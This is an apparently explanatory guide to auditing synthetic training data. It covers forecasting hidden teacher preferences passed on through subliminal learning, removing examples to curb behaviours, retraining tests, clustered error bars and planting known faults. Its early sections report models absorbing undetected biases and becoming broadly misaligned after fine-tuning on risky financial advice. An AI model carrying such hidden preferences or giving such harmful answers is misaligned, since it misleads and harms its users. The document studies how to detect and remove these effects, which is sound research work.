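The researchers tested this on datasets from teachers that had a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to detect the preferences. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the teacher's favourite:

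| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed almost all of the increase, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general. A method that doesn't train the model can easily miss such an effect.

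In a safety test that used two sets of instructions and two sets of code, the forecasts were right about which set of each kind would produce more unsafe answers. But they wrongly predicted that both sets of instructions would do more harm than either set of code.

The choice of α is another weakness. With four of the Reagan texts, the forecast was 15.6% at an α of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model no longer produced coherent text. Wang and colleagues say in the main text that they selected the "best result" for α between 0 and 8, but in the appendix they say they used the highest α at which the model remained coherent and showed the trait most. An auditor could follow the appendix's rule before training, but it favours forecasts of an increase. If "best" meant closest to the trained model's result, the numbers wouldn't be forecasts, because α could only be chosen after training.

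The auditor also has to know which question to ask. Every text in these datasets came from a biased teacher. If only 5% had, those texts would contribute a twentieth as much to the average. Wang and colleagues left mixed datasets for future work. Opposite biases could also cancel out in the average, as opposite leans do.

The method is fast, though. A forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for training.

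### Removing the examples that seem responsible

If an audit correctly identifies the examples behind a behaviour, removing those examples should weaken the behaviour. Rosser and Lee described a test of this in a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to train Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of Ai2's datasets.

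They studied seven broad behaviours: using bold text, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring China's government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Four families of methods ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each behaviour:

- A language-model judge read each example and scored it.
- A probe, which is a logistic regression on the model's activations, looked for signs of the behaviour.
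- An activation method checked whether training had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A gradient method called EKFAC estimated each example's influence on the model's answers.

Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal did little or no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Refusal was the exception, since removing the top-ranked examples reduced it and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

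One apparent success was misleading because the training had evidently gone badly. Removing the examples that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the untuned one on everything else.

The ranking methods weren't simply useless. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

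| Method | Share of removed examples that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Here three of the four methods clearly beat random removal. EKFAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method but reduced misalignment less, so the number of bad-advice examples removed doesn't fully predict how much misalignment falls.

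### Why finding a pattern doesn't remove its effect

An audit measures what is in the data. The effect of removing some examples is a difference between two trained models:

effect of removal = behaviour after training on all examples − behaviour after training on the rest

The difference can be zero even if the auditor found the right examples, because the remaining ones may be enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model has already learned from earlier text how a typical AI assistant talks, including phrases like "your feelings are valid", and needs only 500 examples of any kind to start talking like one. Removing 10% of a 25,000-example dataset leaves 22,500 examples, which is still 45 times as many as the model needs.

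Rosser and Lee favour an explanation of this kind. When they trained the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker and refusal didn't increase. They also tested the model before fine-tuning, either starting its reasoning with "Okay," or counting only its usable answers. This was enough for it to match the fine-tuned model on some behaviours, but not on bold text, validating feelings or refusal.

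Alternatively, the whole dataset might teach each behaviour a little, so that no small group of examples matters much. The researchers haven't ruled this out. Their results also come from one model with a short training run. Only 49% of its answers scored as usable, compared with 98% for the full version of Olmo 3, so some changes in behaviour may reflect how well a model answered overall.

Changing the examples can fail for the same reason as removing them. Rosser and Lee deleted every marker for bold text from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

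### Does the kind of data explain the difference?

Removal has worked better in some preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied Olmo 2 7B, an older model that complied after DPO with certain harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. A probe ranked the 378,000 preference pairs. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced them by 78%.

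Preference data may be easier to repair because DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so much of what they share, such as the general manner of an assistant, should cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the whole answer, including that manner. Preference training also usually starts with a model that already behaves like an assistant, so it has less of that behavior left to bring out.

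Results on bold text give some support to this. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, DPO increased the use of bold text, and removing the relevant tokens from training brought it back towards its level after supervised fine-tuning. They didn't try to remove the bolding that the supervised data had brought out.

Other results don't fit a simple division between the two kinds of data:

| Data | Clear reduction | Little or no clear reduction |
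|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Harmful compliance, invented links | Flattery about physics, odd fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions |
| Supervised examples | Refusal, effects of bad financial advice | Bold text, presenting both sides, validating feelings |

The entries for links, flattery, fan fiction and benchmarks come from Bhalla and colleagues, who tried several remedies besides removal, such as penalising the behaviour in the reward. Filtering out the fan fiction didn't stop DPO from encouraging it. The researchers then found a larger group of such stories in the supervised data from the earlier stage.

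Refusal and harmful compliance are also closely related, and interventions worked on them in both kinds of data. The kind of behaviour may therefore matter as much as the kind of data. Removing examples seems most likely to work if a distinct group of them teaches the behaviour and the model wouldn't show it otherwise. To isolate the role of the data, researchers would need to teach the same model the same behaviour with each kind of data.

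### Testing the repair by retraining

The most direct test of whether a repair matters is to train small models on the dataset before and after the repair. The developer also needs a third version, the original with as many examples removed at random as the repair removed, because a smaller dataset can change the result by itself. All the models should start from the same base model and use the same settings.

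The test items should come from people or from a different generator. Some of them should reverse the suspected cue. For the workplace scenarios, these would be serious wrongdoing without a deadline and trifles with one. The results might look like this invented example:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% |
| Random removal | 89% | 59% |
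| Repaired | 89% | 75% |

The repair improves accuracy on the reversed items by 16 points compared with random removal (75 − 59). A test with only the ordinary items would have shown no benefit. To test a repair of slant, the developer would instead ask the models about rent control and compare the average lean of their answers.

Training results also depend on chance, for example on the order of the examples, so each version needs several runs. If the standard deviation between runs is s and each version has k runs, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of s√(2/k). With a standard deviation of 4 points and five runs per version, the standard error is about 2.5 points. An improvement of 16 points would be clear, but one of 3 points could easily be chance.

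Three versions with five runs each make 15 training runs. Wang and colleagues took 2,519 seconds to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on the panda data, so 15 such runs would take about ten and a half hours on one GPU. That is manageable for one repair, but the time multiplies when there are many candidates. Rosser and Lee's four methods, seven behaviours and two levels of removal make 56 combinations, and they report that retraining took most of their time and money.

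### When the final model is larger

Developers often test data on small models because they can't afford to train the final model repeatedly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) calls this a standard approach and argues that data influences models consistently across sizes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the reliability of small training runs depends on how the small models are trained. They compared 23 versions of pretraining data on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In one comparison, a dataset did better than a more strictly deduplicated version of itself, but a slightly higher learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed the result. A developer using small runs to test whether removing near-duplicates helps could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the learning rate.

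They explain this with an approximation for one training step with learning rate η:

change in test loss ≈ −ηg + ½η²c

Here g measures how well the training data's gradient matches that of the test data, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces the improvement from a training step. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and c = 10, and dataset B has g = 0.8 and c = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 with A and 0.0078 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.05 with A and 0.06 with B, so B looks better.

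The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate, at which the first term dominates. Lowering the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation between the datasets' ranking under a small model and their ranking under a carefully tuned larger model to over 0.95. But those rankings were based on test loss in pretraining. The remedy may not suit a test for a slant or a shortcut, because a small model trained at such a low rate may barely change its behaviour.

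Ye and colleagues provide some evidence about behaviour. They first found their side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Of their 6,575 datasets, 82% also produced the side effect in a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family, and 72% produced it in all five other models tested. The share was 53% for datasets whose effects three language models had all failed to predict, and 84% for those whose effects all three had predicted. Some effects did not reappear even when the researchers retrained the same model.

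A test on a small model can also understate a problem, such as repetition that only a stronger model would detect. Running the comparison at two or three model sizes would show whether the repair's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger, though the developer would still have to extrapolate to the final model.

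## How are the checks combined on one dataset?

The example here is an invented dataset of 2,000 scenarios that set privacy against safety. In one, a hotel clerk finds a guest's note that hints at suicide and wonders whether to call the guest's emergency contact. In another, a landlord asks a neighbour for camera footage of a tenant's visitors. The generator wrote a family of four scenarios from each of 500 seeds. Each scenario has a label for the better option, "share" or "keep private". All scenarios in a family have the same label, and each label has 1,000 scenarios.

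The checks depend on one another, so the auditor should run them in this order:

1. Read raw texts.
2. Find the scenario families and near-duplicates.
3. Run the surface-feature classifier with families kept together.
4. Rate the lean.
5. Repair the dataset.
6. Repeat every check.

### Reasons for the order

The auditor first reads about 20 texts from each combination of generator and prompt, because a broken pipeline would invalidate every later measurement. Deleting broken texts can change the mix of labels. For *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated 10,000 course reviews, each labelled with one to three aspects of the course, such as workload or grading. The generator hit its length limit on 841 of them. Only 7% of these had three labelled aspects, compared with 33% of the rest, so deleting them would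 have removed mostly reviews with one or two labelled aspects.

Reading can also guide later checks. For *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of science questions, six doctoral students read half of the items and found problems in 0.4% of them. The researchers then screened the other half for the same kinds of problem. This saves time, but such a screen can miss faults that the readers hadn't seen.

The classifier needs the families so that related texts stay on one side of every split. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) used voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, and found that keeping each person's recordings on one side of the split lowered the AUC from 0.892 to 0.693.

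Labels can also leak into the features. An auditor might replace each job title with the fraction of its scenarios labelled "share". If that calculation uses the whole dataset, it includes the test labels. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that this mistake raised the AUC by almost 0.10 on one dataset and barely changed it on another, where it was already close to 1.

Rating slant is the last of the four checks because it costs the most per text and because the auditor needs the families of near-duplicates to choose a good sample. Repairs should wait until all four checks are done, since two findings may have the same cause.

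### Two findings with one cause

In the invented dataset, the classifier has an AUC of 0.64, mostly because "share" scenarios are longer. The lean judges rate only the wording, because the facts are supposed to favour the right answer. On a scale where positive numbers favour sharing, "share" scenarios average +0.42 and "keep private" scenarios −0.18.

The overall mean is only +0.12, but the wording still predicts the label. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and are roughly normally distributed within each label, they predict the label with an AUC of about 0.72. This makes them a better predictor than length, and neither the surface features nor the overall mean would reveal it. An auditor should therefore also compare the lean of the two labels.

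Reading some of the longest texts explains both results. The generator wrote long, vivid descriptions of dangers, which made the texts longer and more slanted. A developer who knew only about the length might pad the shorter texts, which would leave the slanted wording in place. Cutting the vivid passages would reduce both problems.

### Repairs that cause new faults

The near-duplicate search found 400 scenarios that the developer could delete. The generator had fewer ideas for privacy, so 360 of them have the label "keep private". If the deleted texts have the average lean for their label, deleting them changes the dataset like this:

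| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Labelled "share" | 1,000 (50%) | 960 (60%) |
| Labelled "keep private" | 1,000 (50%) | 640 (40%) |
| Mean lean | +0.12 | +0.18 |

The lean rose by half, although nobody edited the text. A model that always answers "share" would now be right 60% of the time.

The developer could restore the balance by having the generator write 320 new "keep private" scenarios. But if these come from a new prompt, any feature typical of that prompt's texts will help predict the label. For example, a phrase that occurred in all 320 new texts and nowhere else would be in a third of the 960 "keep private" texts and none of the "share" texts. The AUC of a yes/no feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between its rates in the two classes, so this phrase would have an AUC of 0.67. Using the new prompt to write "share" scenarios as well would weaken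 this link.

Rewriting carries the same risk. If another model tones down only the "share" scenarios, its style will distinguish them from the others. The model should rewrite texts with both labels, including some that don't need toning down.

Pruning to fix one fault can also bring back another. If the developer deletes the longest "share" scenarios to hide the length cue, whole topics may disappear, much as pruning TruthfulQA removed most of its politics questions. So the developer has to rerun every check after a repair, including those the dataset passed the first time.

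### Error bars for related scenarios

Each text needs ratings from several judges with the sides named in both orders, so the auditor rates only 400 of the 2,000 scenarios. The mean lean of these 400 is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the 400 ratings are independent, the standard error is 0.8/√400, or 0.04, and the 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.04, which runs from 0.04 to 0.20. The whole interval is above zero, so the dataset would seem to favour sharing.

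But suppose the auditor drew 100 whole families, and the ratings of two scenarios in the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

Here m is the number of texts per family and ρ is the correlation. The 400 ratings hold as much information as 160 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.04 × √2.5, or 0.063, and the interval runs from −0.004 to 0.244, which just includes zero.

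In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that uses the ratings directly:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − s̄)(t − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of ratings and s̄ is their mean. The sum covers every ordered pair of different ratings s and t from the same family. Each family of four has 12 such pairs, so 100 families have 1,200. With a correlation of 0.5, the average product is 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.32, and the sum is 384. The formula gives √(0.0016 + 384/160,000), which is again 0.063.

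The correction can be large in real data. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for benchmarks with related questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

A better sample avoids most of the problem at no extra cost:

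| How the auditor picks 400 scenarios | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 400 families | 1.0 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| At random from all 2,000 | 1.3 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| 100 whole families | 2.5 | −0.004 to 0.244 |

Whole families are still useful for estimating the correlation, or for checking how the judges react to small changes in a scenario.

These intervals describe the generator, because they treat the 500 families as a sample of everything it might write. An interval for the slant of these 2,000 scenarios alone is narrower, because the auditor has already rated a fifth of the families. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 − 100/500) gives 0.057 and an interval of about 0.01 to 0.23. The same 400 ratings can therefore show that this dataset leans towards sharing without quite showing that the generator does, so the auditor has to say whether the interval describes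 the dataset or the generator.

Even when an audit finds no errors, grouping items into families changes the upper limit on the error rate. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems, reports an expert audit that found no errors in 209 versions. These came from 149 families, and the versions in a family share a program that computes the answer. If all 209 are treated as independent, the error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Counting each family once raises that limit to 2.0%.

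### Limits fixed in advance

The auditor should decide beforehand what range of lean is tolerable and pass the dataset only if the whole interval lies within it. It would be a mistake to pass the dataset because the interval for 100 whole families includes zero. Less precise estimates have wider intervals, so almost any dataset would pass by that rule if the auditor rated only ten texts.

Suppose the limit is 0.2 in either direction. Researchers often use a 90% interval for this kind of test, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing a dataset exactly at the limit to 5%. With 100 whole families, the 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.22, past the limit, so the dataset fails. With one scenario from each of 400 families, it runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so the dataset passes. Under this rule, more precise evidence makes it easier for an acceptable dataset to pass. *Target leakage, not model class,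 explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used the same kind of rule to compare heart-disease models, with 90% intervals and a band of 0.005 AUC set in advance.

Developers can also write the limits as automatic tests. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of loan-default datasets, runs its leakage tests whenever someone changes the data. No numeric column may predict the label with an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05, and the correlation between a row's position in the file and its label must stay below 0.1. The audit admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven, three of them over licensing. An AUC limit of 0.95 catches only extreme leaks, so a dataset of scenarios would need a much stricter limit.

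A limit set in advance is useful only if the researchers accept the result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, used a program to sort models' replies and had another model check a sample. They had required at least 85% agreement. In one class, the program and the second model agreed on 32 of 38 replies, or 84.2%, and Yang and Wang reported that the check had fallen short, although one more matching reply would have been enough.

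### Many tests at once

The privacy audit could easily include twelve tests: two of the classifiers, and ten of the mean lean on five topics as scored by each of two judges. If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. If the smallest p-value in the privacy audit were 0.01, it would become 0.12 and no longer be significant. Yang and Wang applied the method when they tested whether classifiers could use the stated inputs to identify which of their engineering problems were impossible. None of the results remained significant, but they note that their samples were small, so the tests could have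 missed a weak cue.

A permutation test needs enough shuffles for its result to be significant after correction. With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which becomes about 0.24 when the correction multiplies it by 12. Reaching a corrected p-value of 0.05 takes at least 239 shuffles.

The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on one benchmark. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant.

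Holm's method suits a decision to reject the dataset, but it may be too strict for a search through thousands of words. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words, which suits a list that a person will check anyway.

### Datasets repaired until they pass

None of these corrections accounts for repeated repairs. Suppose the limit for the classifier's AUC is 0.53, a leak in the dataset gives it a true AUC of 0.55, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single measurement then falls below the limit 16% of the time. If a developer tries ten useless repairs and measures the AUC independently after each one, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

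A repair can also fix the measured features but leave other leaks in place, as the pruning of TruthfulQA did. Namjoo and colleagues tried ten limits from 0.51 to 0.60 before choosing 0.53. They warn that a longer feature list could catch more leaks but might let the pruning overfit, fitting the quirks of the audit instead of removing the fault.

Besides held-out features, the fresh audit therefore needs embedding models, judges and families that played no part in the repair. The auditor should choose all of these at the start and leave them unused:

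| Used during the repair | Used in the fresh audit |
|---|---|
| Length, negations and hedges | Word counts and formatting |
| One embedding model | A model from another developer, and plot outlines |
| Two lean judges | A judge unrelated to either of them |
| The families already rated | Families that nobody has rated |

If the dataset fails the fresh audit and the developer uses the results to repair it again, the same audit can't serve as a fresh test of the repaired dataset. The next audit needs other tools, or at least newly written scenarios that go through the same pipeline.

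The record should also show failed checks. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models correct their own code, two of its automatic audits failed after the experiments. The researchers investigated before changing any code, kept the original verdicts, and reported the later ones separately with dated amendments. Readers can then judge whether an amendment fixed a real error in the audit or merely produced a pass.

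### Planting known faults

When an audit finds nothing, the dataset may be good or the checks may be unable to detect its faults. To find out which, the auditor can plant faults in copies of the dataset and see whether the checks detect them. Some copies should stay unchanged to measure false alarms, and whoever runs the checks shouldn't know which copies contain planted faults.

For the privacy dataset, useful faults would include:

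- **A leak.** A program adds "currently" to 60% of the "share" scenarios and 40% of the others, which gives that word an AUC of 0.60. A word-count classifier should find it, while a classifier that uses only length and negations probably won't.
- **Near-duplicates.** A person retells 50 scenarios with new names and settings.
- **A lean.** People add loaded words that favour sharing to 100 scenarios, and the judges' ratings of these should rise.

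If the search finds 40 of the 50 planted near-duplicates, its detection rate is 80%. It found 400 near-duplicates in the original dataset, so the dataset may contain 400/0.8 = 500, with about 100 undetected. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 67% to 89%, so the number undetected could be from about 50 to 200. These estimates assume that real near-duplicates are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

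Planting faults at several strengths shows how large a fault has to be before the audit detects it. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) tested measures of synthetic data quality this way in *SynAE*, using benchmarks for AI agents. They hid between 10% and 90% of the tokens in the instructions and had a model fill the gaps. They also made some datasets that repeated a small number of examples and others that contained invalid answers. No single measure was enough to describe the quality of a dataset.

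### How well did a judge find altered labels?

Aperstein and Apartsin used planted faults to test a judge that checks whether a review supports its labels. They started with real student feedback that people had labelled, and made 1,200 variants. Some kept the human labels, some reversed the sentiment, and some added an aspect that the review didn't mention. The judge made 2,482 decisions about single labels:

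| Label | Correct decision | Judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original human label | Keep | 69% |
| Reversed sentiment | Reject | 89% |
| Aspect not in the review | Reject | 87% |

Overall, 78% of the decisions were right, and Cohen's kappa was 0.56. The judge and the model that had written the course reviews both came from OpenAI. That doesn't explain the agreement, because Google's Gemini had a slightly higher kappa of 0.62 as the judge.

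The judge's precision was 88%, meaning that 88% of the labels it kept were sound. This figure depends on how many faults the researchers planted, and the judge's success rates imply that about 56% of the test labels were sound. In a dataset of 1,000 labels where 95% are sound, a judge with the same success rates would reject 44 of the 50 faulty labels but also about 295 of the 950 sound ones, so only 13% of its rejections would be real faults. Detection and false-alarm rates are therefore more useful to another auditor than precision.

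Reversed labels are also cruder than most real errors. To test the judge on the synthetic reviews themselves, Aperstein and Apartsin had three people check 300 of them. At least two of the three confirmed that the labelled aspect was present in 54.6% of cases in the quarter the judge scored lowest, and in 78.6% in the quarter it scored highest. The difference was 24 percentage points, with an interval of 12 to 36 from a bootstrap that resampled whole reviews. The scores therefore help identify wrong labels, but many low-scoring labels were sound.

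### Why a flag rate isn't a fault rate

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) audited the four datasets they used to train models, which together contain about 534,000 medical questions and answers. Two judges checked 200 random rows from each dataset. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 12.2% of the rows (95% interval 9.8% to 14.7%) and Gemma-4-31B flagged 9.7% (7.5% to 12.0%).

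These percentages are weighted by the size of each set. The smallest set, made up of short patient cases, has a quarter of the sampled rows but only 4.5% of the full dataset, so a plain average would have given it far too much weight. Gemini flagged 24% of that set's rows and Gemma flagged 9%, a much wider gap than in the totals.

The intervals cover only the luck of which rows the researchers drew. To see how often the judges themselves are wrong, they can be compared with a clinician who reviewed 60 items from an earlier version of the dataset:

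| | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 10 items the clinician rejected | 9 | 8 |
| Flagged, of 50 items the clinician accepted | 17 | 11 |
| Factual errors found, of 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hallucinations found, of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The judges flagged most of the bad items, but often without finding the specific fault. They also flagged many good ones. If their error rates stayed the same, an auditor could correct for them:

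fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Gemini, this gives (0.122 − 0.34) / (0.90 − 0.34), or −39%, which is impossible. The result for Gemma is also negative, so the judges must have raised far fewer false alarms on the final dataset than on the clinician's 60 items. Those items came from an earlier version of the dataset, and the clinician's results don't include the existing public questions that make up over a third of the final data.

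The fault rate of the final dataset is therefore unknown. It could be below 10% if most flags are false alarms, or higher if the judges miss many errors. A clinician could narrow the estimate by reviewing a random subset of the same 200-row samples, including rows that neither judge flagged.

### What an audit report should state

- The number of texts and families, and the balance of labels, before and after repair.
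- The generator's version, prompts and settings.
- How many raw texts people read from each condition, and what they found.
- The features, embedding models and judges, and any relation between the judges and the generator.
- The limits for passing, and when the auditor set them.
- Every test, including failed ones, and the correction for multiple tests.
- An interval for each result that accounts for families, and whether it describes the dataset or the generator.
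- Detection and false-alarm rates on planted faults.
- Each repair in order, and the results of the fresh audit.
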